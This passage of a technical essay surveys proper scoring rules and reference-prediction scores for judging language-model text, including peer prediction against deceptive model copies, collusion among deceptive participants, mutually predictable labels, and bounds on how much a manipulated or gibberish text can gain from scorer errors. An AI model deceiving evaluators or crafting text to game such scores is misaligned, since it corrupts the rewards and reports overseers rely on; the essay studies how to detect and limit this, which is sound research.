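Results for individual pairs of models follow the pattern less regularly, so relative size is evidently not the only thing that matters. A scorer with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B a higher score than the deceptive copy on 80 per cent of questions. But Qwen2.5-7B did equally well at scoring copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model about a fifth of its size. Qwen2.5-3B gave the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B the higher score only 44 per cent of the time, worse than chance.

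A score can also separate honest from deceptive answers without identifying the correct ones. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer, -0.04 with a 3-billion one and -0.16 with a 7-billion one. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for a good score, but this doesn't explain why two of them are negative. They recommend testing several scorers on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best, which seems essential given these results.

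Peer prediction might simply reward answers that resemble the majority. To check this, Qiu and colleagues ran tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and with participants from three model families. Weaker scorers kept their advantage in these tests. They also kept it when the deceptive model had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

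The makeup of the group did matter in another test, which used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a seven-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, a participant still generally gained by switching to honesty, even when the other three were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, and they describe their results on collusion as preliminary.

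The method also takes more computation than a judge. Scoring two eight-billion-parameter models on all the questions with a seven-billion-parameter scorer takes 20 to 80 hours on one GPU, while a judge of that size takes 10 to 30 hours to rate one model. Most of each answer is reasoning, so the reasoning dominates the score. A designer who cares mainly about the conclusion could score that part separately.

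### A reference written after the candidates

The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that the candidate cannot affect the reference. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) depart from this assumption in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. They had three small models answer each mathematics question in turn, each reading the earlier answers first. The last answer served as the reference, on the theory that a model can recognise a good solution more easily than it can find one.

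Each earlier answer x then got a score of log q(y given x) − log q(y), where y is the last answer and q is the model that wrote x. With this reference, a persuasive mistake can get a high score, because the last model may read and repeat it. Using the score as a reward would encourage such mistakes.

Feng and colleagues trained each model on its own answer and used the score only to set the size of the update, not as a reward. Higher scores gave smaller updates. The weight is 1/(1 + exp(r/3)), where r is the score. An answer that leaves the last answer no more probable scores 0 and gets a weight of 0.5, while a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.27 and a score of 9 gives 0.05.

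The formula trains each model to repeat its own answer, so it most strongly reinforces the answers that predict the reference worst. They instead describe this as moving models that disagree with the last answer towards it. The last model trains on the reference itself, and the order of the models changes between rounds of training, so some of the benefit may come from models taking turns in the last position.

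After five rounds, accuracy rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on a set of harder problems and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Training on the majority answer produced smaller gains. On the equations, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 21.4 to 25.5 per cent with the new method but fell to 20.2 per cent with majority answers. The gains levelled off in later rounds.

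Feng and colleagues tested the models on the same questions used in training, though the models had not been shown the answers. They leave tests on new questions and on subjects other than mathematics to future work. Their results suggest that models can learn something from each other's mathematics, but are not evidence that rewarding this score would make models truthful.

### Labels that predict each other

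Instead of using peers, a designer can also look for a set of answers that support one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave a model many unlabelled claims and searched for the "true" and "false" labels that were most predictable from each other. Their mutual predictability score is the sum, over all claims, of the log-probability of each label given all the other claims and their labels. Each label is therefore the reference in one term and part of the candidate in the others.

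The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled claims, and fixes any contradictions that result. It keeps changes that raise the score and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels.

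| Task | Human or benchmark labels | GPT-4o's labels | Mutually predictable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Checking answers in TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The model's labels were far better than people's on the last task, where people were right only 60 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

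The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because it suggests that the model distinguished truth from popular misconceptions when it labeled claims instead of continuing a text. But the benchmark's true and false answers also differ in style, so the model may have based some of its labels on style.

Giving every claim the same label earns a high mutual predictability score, because a model that has seen two thousand labels of "true" will predict the next one with near certainty. Wen and colleagues prevented this by penalising contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to a maths problem as correct, or labelling reply A as better than reply B and B as better than A. Without this penalty, the search almost always ended with a single label for every claim when the task was to choose between replies, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

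The method also fails when the designer wants labels based on a concept that is not prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The labels were no better than chance. Many labellings are consistent, and the search finds one that reflects a prominent concept, which may not be the one the designer intended.

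One experiment suggests that the remaining mistakes are not random. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted some of a set of correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels, and models performed worse with the corrupted set. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the model's labels fit its own understanding of the task. If so, its wrong labels also fit that understanding, and further checks by the same model are unlikely to find them.

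*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a model assigns to its own behaviour, and argues that favouring coherent answers prevents overfitting, much as favouring simple explanations does. Pretrained models are a good basis for this because they are the best available approximation to the process that generates the data. But that process is largely people writing, so the argument is less reassuring where people tend to write falsehoods.

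### Turning an expert's text into questions

If the designer scored a candidate by how well it predicts the exact words of an expert's reference, much of the score would depend on style and incidental details. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) instead uses a language model to convert both texts into answers to the same questions, then applies a proper scoring rule to those answers.

They developed the method for courses in which students review each other's homework, and the instructor reviews some of the same work. It has five steps:

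1. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as "the base case of the proof is correct".
2. For each instructor review, the model records whether it agrees or disagrees with each point.
3. The designer counts how often the instructor agrees with each point, which gives the prior probability.
4. The model reads the student's review and records whether it agrees with each point, disagrees, or doesn't mention it.
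5. A proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's, and the designer combines the scores for all the points.

The method treats silence as a forecast equal to the prior. It also assumes that a student either knows the answer to a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. Wu and Hartline think this assumption fits homework reviews, where students usually support what they say with evidence, but the assumption excludes a reviewer who thinks a proof is probably wrong.

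A "V-shaped" rule scores each point, and gives more credit for a correct answer when that answer is surprising. Suppose the instructor finds that 20 per cent of submissions have a mistake in the base case. Under the version in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the scores are as follows.

| Student's review | Instructor finds a mistake | Instructor finds none | Average for a student who guesses |
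|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a mistake | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Says the base case is correct | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework gets 0.5 on average whatever she writes. One who checks it and reports what she finds gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. (One version of Wu and Hartline's paper swaps the two scores for wrong answers. A student could then earn 0.575 by always saying that the base case is correct, so the rule would not be proper.)

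Wu and Hartline tested the method on 628 student reviews from two undergraduate algorithms courses and a graduate course. Its rankings of students agreed well with rankings by the instructor's grades for their reviews, and better than rankings based on the students' numerical ratings of the homework did. Its scores also matched students' overall course grades better than the instructor's review grades did. When Wu and Hartline instead asked GPT directly to compare a student's review with the instructor's, they found that students could manipulate their reviews to get higher grades.

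### Fitting a proper rule to human grades

The V-shaped rule gives every point equal weight if the designer averages the scores, but an instructor may care much more about a flaw in an algorithm than about untidy writing. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore search among the many proper rules for the one whose scores come closest to a set of human grades.

For each point, the rule consists of six scores, one for each combination of the three things a student can do and the two things the instructor can find. These scores minimise the squared difference from the instructor's grades, subject to two conditions. A student who knows the answer must do at least as well by stating it as by anything else, and a student who knows only the prior must do at least as well by staying silent. The problem is convex, so a standard optimisation method can find the best solution.

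They used 516 reviews from two algorithms courses, which covered 22 assignments. The instructor had graded each review from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Mean squared error | Correlation with instructor's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted proper rule | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| Same grade for every review | 3.74 | none |
| Average of V-shaped scores | 9.54 | 0.29 |
| V-shaped score on the most promising point | 18.36 | 0.21 |

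The correlations are a fairer comparison than the errors, because nobody had adjusted the V-shaped scores to the instructor's scale. The fitted rule did about as well when the target was a language model's grade, with a correlation of 0.71. In the assignment that Lu, Wu and colleagues examined in detail, the rule also gave little weight to points about clarity and more to points about correctness.

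These correlations may overstate how well the rules would fit new reviews. There are only about 23 reviews per assignment, and every extra point adds six numbers to fit, so a rule can fit chance patterns in the data. A designer should measure the fit on reviews that weren't used to choose the numbers. The chosen rule is proper regardless of how well it fits, because the search considers only proper rules.

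### What survives when the reading model makes mistakes

Wu and Hartline's method inherits the properness of the scoring rule if the language model reads every text correctly. Properness can fail if the model misreads what the student has said. The first step, choosing the list of points, matters less, because a bad list makes the score less useful but doesn't reward lying about the points.

Lu, Wu and colleagues credit Wu and Hartline with a theorem that the method remains proper if the model misreads a student's position on each point less than half of the time and reads the instructor's reviews correctly. For example, suppose a student knows that there is a mistake, and the model reverses her statement 10 per cent of the time. Under the V-shaped rule, she scores 0.9 on average by reporting the mistake, 0.1 by denying it and 0.5 by staying silent. Reporting the mistake remains her best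 choice until the model reverses her statement half of the time.

This calculation relies on silence scoring halfway between a right and a wrong answer. A fitted rule can give silence a higher score and still satisfy both conditions above. If reporting a mistake scored 1, saying nothing about it scored 0.9 and denying it scored 0, a 20 per cent chance of reversal would lower the expected score for reporting it to 0.8, and the student would do better to say nothing. Anyone who fits a rule should therefore repeat the calculation with the reading model's actual error rate.

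A weaker guarantee holds however badly the model misreads reviews. A student who hasn't looked at the homework can't average more than the score for "I don't know", even if she has found wording that reliably confuses the model. The model turns whatever she writes into a set of answers that can't depend on what is in the homework. Since the rule is proper, no fixed set of answers scores higher on average than the prior when the truth is drawn from the prior. This guarantee requires the model to read the student's review without seeing the homework or the instructor's review of it, because otherwise its mistakes could depend on the truth.

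Wu and Hartline's result protects against students who do no work, which is often the main concern, but it doesn't ensure that students who do the work report everything they find. These methods also treat the instructor's view as the truth, so a student who correctly disagrees with the instructor loses points.

### Scoring the forecast that a reader makes

Events provide a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A text seldom states a probability for every event it bears on, but a reader can supply one. Band and colleagues (2024) call a text linguistically calibrated if it lets its readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They trained a language model with rewards based on the forecasts a reader made after reading its text.

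If the writer receives the reader's log score, she does best by choosing the text that brings the reader's forecast closest to her own belief. For example, a writer who thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 and has three sentences to choose from would do best with the one that brings the reader's forecast closest to 0.7.

| Text | Reader's forecast of rain | Writer's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "It will rain tomorrow." | 0.95 | -0.935 |
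| "It will probably rain tomorrow." | 0.75 | -0.617 |
| "It may or may not rain tomorrow." | 0.50 | -0.693 |

The second sentence scores close to the maximum of -0.611, which she would get if the reader's forecast were exactly 0.7. The first sentence overstates her confidence, and the third leaves out what she knows. Rewarding the sentence that best conveys her confidence is an advantage over the homework method, in which a reviewer can only agree, disagree or say nothing.

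The score rewards informative text as well as calibration. A writer who reports only the long-run frequency of rain scores lower on average than one who also gives today's barometer reading. If the reader interprets the text correctly, the difference between the two writers' average scores is the information the barometer adds about the weather.

If the writer knows that the only question will be about rain, she can write one accurate sentence about rain and make up the rest of the page. Drawing the questions at random after she finishes writing gives her a reason to express the right confidence in every claim that might come up. She still has no incentive to be accurate about claims that nobody will check.

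The reader's forecast should also depend on the text. A reader that already knows the answer will give the same forecast whatever the writer says, so the writer's score won't depend on her honesty. Qiu and colleagues' explanation for the success of weak scorers suggests that a less knowledgeable reader would be better here too, provided that it can understand the text. A reader that takes "probably" to mean 0.95 would lead the writer to use weaker words than she otherwise would.

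A training run needs many scores, and waiting for events to happen is slow. Developers can instead use questions whose answers are already known, as long as the answers are hidden from both the writer and the reader. Answers that appear in the writer's training data are less suitable, because a good score might reflect memory instead of judgement. A writer that can influence the event may also be able to get a high score by making its forecast come true.

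### Which reference to use

Events and verified answers are the best references where they exist, because a mistake shared by every model cannot change them. They suit forecasts, calculations and factual questions that someone can check. They are little help in judging whether an argument is convincing or a review is thorough.

Expert texts can cover those subjects, and converting them into specific points reduces the influence of style. Expert texts make the most sense when experts can review a sample of the work and there are enough similar items for the designer to estimate the priors. The guarantee against uninformed reports is also useful when the people or models being evaluated might try to confuse the reading model.

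Peer answers are easy to obtain and can cover questions that no available expert can answer. The case for using them is strongest in mathematics and science, when the peers make different mistakes and at most a minority of them are deceptive. Mutually predictable labels are even easier to obtain, since one model can produce them alone, but the designer must check that the model has found the intended concept.

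A designer can use peer answers as references for most questions and verified answers for a random sample. The sample should include questions that many people get wrong, because agreement is most misleading there. If the peer score falls when a candidate corrects a known misconception, the designer should not use that score as a reward on similar questions.

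## What an inaccurate scorer costs

The proof that honesty is optimal under a reference-prediction score assumes that the scorer's forecasts are the true probabilities. No language model forecasts that well, so a lie can score better than the truth, however carefully the designer chose the reference. The gain from lying depends on how wrong the scorer's forecasts are after an honest report and after the lie.

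### The gain from a lie

Suppose the generator knows x, so the reference follows P(y given x). If it submits some other text x′, the scorer forecasts q(y given x′), and the generator's expected score is

Σ P(y given x) log q(y given x′) = −H(y given x) − KL(P given x to q given x′)

An honest report has the same expected score with x in place of x′. Subtracting it cancels the entropy and leaves the gain from reporting x′ instead of x:

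KL(P given x to q given x) − KL(P given x to q given x′)

A dishonest report scores higher on average than an honest one if it happens to produce the more accurate forecast. The second term is never negative, so the gain can't exceed the first term, the scorer's error after an honest report. Subtracting a baseline log q(y) from the score doesn't change the gain, even if the baseline is badly wrong, because the baseline is the same for both reports.

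When the restaurant reviewer has a good signal, her honest peer says "good" with probability 0.6. An overconfident scorer might forecast "good" with probability 0.95 after she reports "good" and 0.4 after she reports "bad". Her expected score is then 0.6 log 0.95 + 0.4 log 0.05 = -1.229 if she is honest and 0.6 log 0.4 + 0.4 log 0.6 = -0.754 if she lies, so she gains 0.475 by lying. The most she could gain by lying is 0.556, and the 0.081 shortfall is the error of the forecast that follows her lie.

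This scorer correctly predicts that praise from one reviewer makes praise from the other more likely, but it overstates the effect, which lowers an honest reviewer's score whenever her peer disagrees. With a milder exaggeration, such as a forecast of 0.75 after "good", honesty would still score higher than lying. The two would score equally at about 0.78.

The next table keeps the forecast of 0.95 after "good" and varies the forecast after "bad".

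| Forecast of "good" after a "bad" report | Expected score for lying | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | -1.818 | -0.589 |
| 0.3 | -0.865 | 0.364 |
| 0.4 | -0.754 | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | -0.673 | 0.556 |

The reviewer reaches the ceiling by lying only in the last row, where the lie makes the scorer's forecast exactly right. In the first row, the scorer is just as overconfident about bad reports, and the reviewer is better off telling the truth.

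With the original scorer (0.95 and 0.4), a reviewer with a bad signal has no reason to lie. Her peer says "good" with probability 0.3, so her expected score is -0.632 if she is honest and -2.112 if she says "good". Both kinds of reviewer therefore do best by saying "bad", and their reports no longer carry any information about the restaurant.

### Why the ceiling holds for any text

The ceiling on the average score is the same even if x′ is gibberish, flattery or an instruction to the scorer. The scorer's probabilities over all possible references sum to at most one, so a string that makes some references more probable has to make others less probable. Someone who knows only x can't do better on average than the forecast P(y given x), which earns −H(y given x). A language model that marks answers out of ten isn't constrained this way, and a string that confuses it could earn ten for every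 item.

The scorer therefore affects the ceiling only through its error after honest texts. This helps the designer, who can collect honest texts but can't list every strange string that a training procedure might find.

Lu and colleagues use this argument to prove that their mechanism is approximately honest. They assume that the scorer's KL error is at most ε after every honest report, and conclude that no other report scores more than ε above an honest one on average. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who has done no work can't average more than −H(y) whatever she writes, so an honest, hard-working reviewer outscores her by at least I(x; y) − ε on average.

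In the restaurant example, the mutual information I(x; y) is only 0.045, so an average scorer error of 0.05 would remove the guarantee that visiting the restaurant scores better than submitting a blank review. With a synopsis in the scorer's context, the guaranteed margin over a reviewer who does nothing becomes I(x; y given θ) − ε. Lu and colleagues show that this margin is smaller than it is without the synopsis if the scorer's error stays the same, so a smaller error is enough to remove the guarantee.

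Higher pay can restore the incentive to work, but it also raises the reward for lying. Suppose a visit costs $5 of effort and ε is 0.02. To ensure that the visit is worthwhile, the evaluator must offer 5 / (0.0454 − 0.02), or about $197 per unit of score, compared with $110 for a perfect scorer. At that rate, lying could earn up to $3.94.

An average error can also hide large errors on a few reports. If the error averages 0.05 nats but all of it falls on one report in a hundred, the ceiling for those reports is 5 nats. I expect a language model to make its worst forecasts after unusual reports, such as one in which a reviewer identifies a flaw that few others would notice. If so, the guarantee is weakest for reviewers with the most valuable information.

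### When the generator knows more about the reference

The ceiling assumes that the generator knows nothing about the reference beyond what an honest report would convey. Suppose it also knows z, which might be the identity of the person who wrote the reference, or the reference itself. The best possible average score rises to −H(y given x and z), and the most that the generator can gain over an honest report of x becomes

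average scorer error + I(z; y given x)

The second term remains even if the scorer is perfect. Suppose the restaurant reviewer with a good signal finds out what her peer wrote, and the scorer has the true probabilities that the peer writes "good", which are 0.6 after "good" and 0.3 after "bad". She averages -0.449 instead of -0.673 by always repeating her peer's answer, a gain of 0.224. If she could write freely, she might state the peer's answer outright, and her gain could approach 0.673, all the uncertainty that was left.

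Leaks of this kind are easy to overlook. The conference reviews that Lu and colleagues used are on a public website, so a language model trained on that site might have memorised the reference it is supposed to help predict. A generator might also recognise the reference's author from earlier work and imitate their phrasing. If this made each token of a 200-token reference 0.05 nats more predictable, it would add 10 nats to the score without adding any information about the item.

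The derivation already allows the generator to choose its text with complete knowledge of P and q, so general knowledge of how references look does not count as extra knowledge in this sense. Style can still matter, because the scorer may be wrong about it. If one instructor writes all the references as terse notes but the scorer predicts full paragraphs, a candidate written as terse notes would improve the forecast, and the scorer's initial error about style would be part of the ceiling.

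The designer can reduce that part by showing the scorer other texts by the same author, as Qiu and colleagues did, or by rewriting both texts in a standard style before scoring.

### One error or two

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for a wider family of scores, all of which estimate some form of mutual information between candidate and reference. If the average score is within ε of the true mutual information, both for the original candidates and for every manipulated version of them, then no manipulation raises the average score by more than 2ε.

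The manipulated candidates score at most their true mutual information plus ε. By the data-processing inequality, that mutual information is no greater than the original candidates', which is at most the original candidates' score plus ε. Manipulation can therefore raise the score by at most 2ε. Like the ceiling for the log score, the argument requires that whoever manipulates the text has no further access to the reference.

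Xu and colleagues need the second ε because an estimate of mutual information can be too high. With the log score, the scorer's errors after a lie can't help the liar, because a wrong forecast lowers the average of log q(y given x′) below that of the true forecast. The baseline may be wrong in either direction, but it cancels when an honest report and a dishonest one are compared on the same reference. Lu and colleagues therefore need to count the error only once, for honest reports.

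One of the other estimators that Xu and colleagues describe shows the danger. It measures total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the joint probabilities of candidate and reference and the probabilities they would have if they were independent. Let r be the scorer's estimate of P(y given x) / P(y). The score for one pair is then

½ |1 − 1/r|

If r is always correct, the total-variation score averages to the true total variation, which can't exceed 1. But suppose some gibberish makes the scorer give the actual reference a hundredth of its baseline probability. Then r is 0.01 and the score is 49.5. The log score minus the baseline would be log 0.01 = -4.61, a heavy penalty. A designer who uses the total-variation formula has to trust the scorer's probabilities on gibberish as well as on honest texts.

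Xu and colleagues call their assumption a strong condition. They warn that the error may be large for manipulated texts unlike those the scorer scores accurately, so they consider experiments essential. The log score's smaller bound is a good argument for using it when the evaluator can obtain real token probabilities. This argument does not apply to approximations such as the Judgment score, which is not proper even with perfect ratings.

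### How small errors add up over a long reference

The probability of a reference is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the scorer's KL error accumulates over tokens. At each position, the scorer's next-token forecast has some KL divergence from the true distribution, and the error for the whole reference is the expected sum of these divergences. An error of 0.02 nats per token raises perplexity only 2 per cent above the lowest that any forecaster could reach, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 10 nats.

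The significance of a 10-nat error depends on the gap between the scores of good and poor candidates. If Lu and colleagues' scores use natural logarithms, 10 nats is about the average gap between human conference reviews and GPT-3.5's. In that case, an error of that size would leave no guarantee that a manipulated machine-written review scores below an honest human one.

Their references were shorter than 500 tokens. The rewritten conference review they print as an example has about 145 words, or perhaps 180 tokens. The next table divides each of their average differences by 180 to show the error per token that would add up to the same amount.

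| Comparison | Average difference in score | Error per token that would equal it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and GPT-4's | 2.9 | 0.016 |
| Human review and GPT-3.5's | 10.0 | 0.056 |
| Review of this paper and review of another | 20.8 | 0.116 |

Lu and colleagues assumed a value of ε for their theorem rather than measuring it. They acknowledge that current models may not give perfect estimates, and their error was probably larger because they used a chat version of Llama-2 compressed to four bits per weight and had not refined their prompts much. I would be surprised if the scorer's error were below 0.016 nats per token, so the theorem probably gives no protection in the comparison with GPT-4.

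Longer references can add information about the item as well as error, so a designer should compare the error per token with the information per token. Greetings, boilerplate and summaries that every reviewer writes add error without helping to distinguish good candidates from bad ones, so cutting them from the reference raises the ratio of information to error.

Even when the ceiling is large, there may be no lie that reaches it. The generator would need a text that corrects all of the scorer's errors, and many of those errors may have nothing to do with the candidate. For instance, if the scorer misjudges how often reviewers misspell "separable", few plausible candidates would correct that error.

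Qiu and colleagues' results support this caution. Their smallest scorer had 135 million parameters, and they capped answers at 512 tokens. If that scorer was even 0.1 nats per token from the truth, which seems generous for so small a model, the ceiling for a full-length answer was over 50 nats. Yet training on its scores restored most of a deceptive model's lost accuracy. The bound evidently does not explain why the score worked, so a designer who uses such a scorer is relying on experiments rather than on the bound.

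### Estimating the scorer's error

The designer can't measure the scorer's error directly, because she doesn't know the entropy H(y given x). But no forecaster who reads the same candidates can have an expected log-loss below that entropy. If another model r predicts the references better than q does, the difference is a lower estimate of q's error:

average of [log r(y given x) − log q(y given x)] ≤ average scorer error

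To estimate the scorer's minimum error, the designer collects pairs of honest candidates and references, and computes the probability of each reference under the scorer and a second model. The second model could be larger, or it could be the scorer after fine-tuning on other pairs of the same kind. Suppose references average 150 tokens, and fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.92 to 1.85 nats per token. The scorer's error is then at least about 0.07 × 150 = 10.5 nats per reference. If good and poor candidates differ by 5 nats, the bound is too weak to help.

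Some precautions matter here:

- The better model must not have memorised the test references, because that would exaggerate the scorer's error.
- Both models must read the same candidate and context.
- Models often divide text into tokens differently, so the designer should compare total log-probabilities for whole references instead of averages per token.
- The difference varies from pair to pair. If its standard deviation is 15 nats, 225 pairs give a standard error of 1 nat.

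The estimate can show that the scorer is inaccurate but can't confirm that it is accurate. A small improvement may mean that the scorer is nearly perfect, or that both models make the same mistakes. Trying several quite different models makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the value of extra knowledge. The designer lets the better model read something a generator might know, such as earlier reviews by the reference's author, and measures how much further the loss falls. A large fall suggests she should hide the author's identity or standardise the style.

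The designer could then use the better model as the scorer, and Lu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a way to improve their scores. However, a scorer with a lower ceiling may not separate honest from deceptive answers more clearly, since Qiu and colleagues found that weaker scorers often did this better. The designer should check both the ceiling and the separation before switching.

### Many scorers with different beliefs

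A designer could average many scorers instead of improving one. Qiu and colleagues prove that this can restore approximate honesty when participants and scorers disagree about how answers relate to one another. Each participant and scorer has a prior, a joint distribution over everyone's answers. The basic theorem requires these priors to be identical, but a second theorem allows them to differ if they are all drawn independently from a single population of priors.

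The idea is similar to opinion polling. A lie might exploit one scorer's peculiar beliefs, but with many scorers the peculiarities average out, and a lie aimed at one of them gains little. Having many participants does the same for the answers that serve as references. With n participants and m scorers, honesty is an equilibrium up to a gain of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if both m and n are at least

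(16 (I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log [(I₀ + L₀) / ε + A / δ]

Here A is the number of possible answers. The constant I₀ is the largest absolute pointwise mutual information between two participants' answers under any prior, which limits how strongly one answer can predict the other. L₀ is the largest absolute log-ratio between the probabilities that two priors assign to the same answer, which limits how much the priors can disagree.

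For a multiple-choice question with four options, Qiu and colleagues suggest that people might never give any option a probability below 1 per cent. No option can then have a probability above 97 per cent, so each constant is at most log 97 = 4.57 if the limit also applies after seeing another answer. Rounding their sum up to 10, and taking ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem asks for

160 × log (10 + 80) = 720

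participants and as many scorers. Scoring every participant against every other with every scorer would take about 373 million forecasts for one question. Even then, the guarantee is weak. The mutual information between two four-option answers is at most log 4 = 1.39, so an allowance of 1 nat covers most of what an honest participant could earn. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises the requirement to about 8,300.

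The figure of 8,300 may be too low, because the proof contains a term with ε² where the theorem has ε. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Replacing ε with ε² throughout the formula would raise the requirement to about 112,000. The two versions agree when ε = 1.

Free text requires far more participants and scorers. Qiu and colleagues mention strings of fewer than 1,024 ASCII characters as a possible set of answers. ASCII has 128 characters, so the logarithm of the number of such strings is about 1023 × log 128 = 4,964. With the other values unchanged, the theorem requires about 795,000 participants and 795,000 scorers. The constants would also be larger for text, because two models' log-probabilities for a paragraph can easily differ by far more than 10 nats. The training experiment used four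 participants and one scorer, so this guarantee can't explain its success.

The assumption of a single population may be a bigger obstacle than the numbers. Averaging removes errors that differ from scorer to scorer, but not errors they share. If every scorer in the restaurant example forecasts 0.95 after a "good" report, the average of a million forecasts is also 0.95. Language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, and a population of small scorers may differ systematically from the large models whose answers they predict.

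The order of averaging matters too. The theorem applies to a version of the method that averages the scorers' probabilities before taking the logarithm, whereas Qiu and colleagues' basic algorithm adds up the scorers' log scores. This difference can be decisive when scorers disagree strongly, though Qiu and colleagues consider it minor. Suppose half of the scorers forecast 0.9 after a "good" report, the other half forecast 0.3, and all forecast 0.3 after "bad".

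| Method | Honest report of a good signal | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then take the logarithm | -0.673 | -0.865 |
| Average the log scores | -0.925 | -0.865 |

The average probability after "good" is 0.6, which is correct, so honesty scores better than lying under the first method. Lying scores better under the second method because each scorer's error counts in full.

Averaging the probabilities of whole texts has another advantage for long references. The average of m probabilities is at least 1/m times the largest, so the pooled log score is at most log m below the best scorer's. With two scorers, this gap is at most 0.69 nats. If one of them predicts a reference 20 nats better than the other, the pool scores at least 19.3 nats better than the worse one, and the designer does not need to know in advance which scorer to trust.

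Small pools of scorers also helped in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, although those pools combined log-probabilities. Ensembles of three or more scorers tended to be better than their best single member at predicting which participants were honest. Weighting each scorer in inverse proportion to its size made the benefit grow fastest, while some other weightings made larger ensembles worse. Scores also predicted honesty better with more participants.

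## Log-probability, probability or per-token average as a training reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train this reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several chains of thought for a question and training makes the chains with higher rewards more probable. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Computing this reward requires a program that can recognise a correct answer, which is feasible for mathematics and code but much harder for law or medicine.

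Since 2025, several methods have replaced that program with a reference-prediction score. The developer replaces the model's own answer with the known answer and computes the probability that the model assigns to the known answer after its own reasoning. The reasoning is the candidate x, the known answer is the reference y, and the same model is both generator and scorer. The methods differ in which function of this probability they use as the reward, and some of these functions encourage overconfidence.

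### Six rewards for the same prediction

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called VeriFree, which uses as its reward the plain probability q(y given x) of the correct answer y after reasoning x. If only one answer string is correct, this probability equals the average of the usual 0-or-1 reward over answers sampled after x. Using it directly keeps the same objective but removes the randomness of sampling an answer. A chain of reasoning that leads to the right answer 30 per cent of the time always gets a reward of 0.3, instead of sometimes 1 and usually 0.

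Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, point out that one unlikely token can dominate a product of probabilities. In their example, the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one reasoning chain, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The product is five times as high after the second chain, although only one token's probability has changed, by 0.04. They instead use the mean of the token probabilities, which rises only from 0.537 to 0.550.

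*NOVER* (2025) adjusts the reference's per-token perplexity for the length of the reasoning, then rewards each reasoning chain by its rank among the chains for the same question. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents JEPO, which takes the logarithm of the average probability over several chains.

The table gives each reward for the chain with token probabilities 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The reference has n tokens, and L is one plus the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, which is 100 here.

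| Reward | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log q(y given x) | -3.458 |
| Plain probability (VeriFree) | q(y given x) | 0.0315 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (1/n) Σ q(yₜ given x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) | 0.550 |
| Mean log-probability per token | (1/n) log q(y given x) | -1.153 |
| *NOVER* | Rank of exp[−log q(y given x) / (nL)], lowest first | 1.228 before ranking |
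| JEPO | log of the average of q(y given xᵢ) over the chains xᵢ | -3.969 for the two chains together |

### When the answer is uncertain

Properness matters even when every training question comes with one reference answer. A model that is right on 70 per cent of questions of some kind, and can't tell which ones, is in the same position as the rain forecaster. Some questions also have several acceptable answers, but the data contain only one of them.

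The log-probability is still strictly proper when used as a training reward, but the plain probability is the linear score, which rewards the model for putting all its probability on the most likely answer.

The mean token probability rewards overconfidence at each token, which can even lead the model to favor an answer that isn't the most likely one. Suppose a question asks which city will host an event, and the answer is San Francisco with probability 0.40, New York with 0.35 and New Delhi with 0.25, where each name is two tokens. "New" is the most likely first token, at 0.60, and "York" is the most likely token after it. The model therefore gets the highest average reward, 0.675, by assigning "New York" probability 1. Assigning probability 1 to "San Francisco", the most likely city, gets at most 0.575, and reporting the true probabilities gets 0.614.

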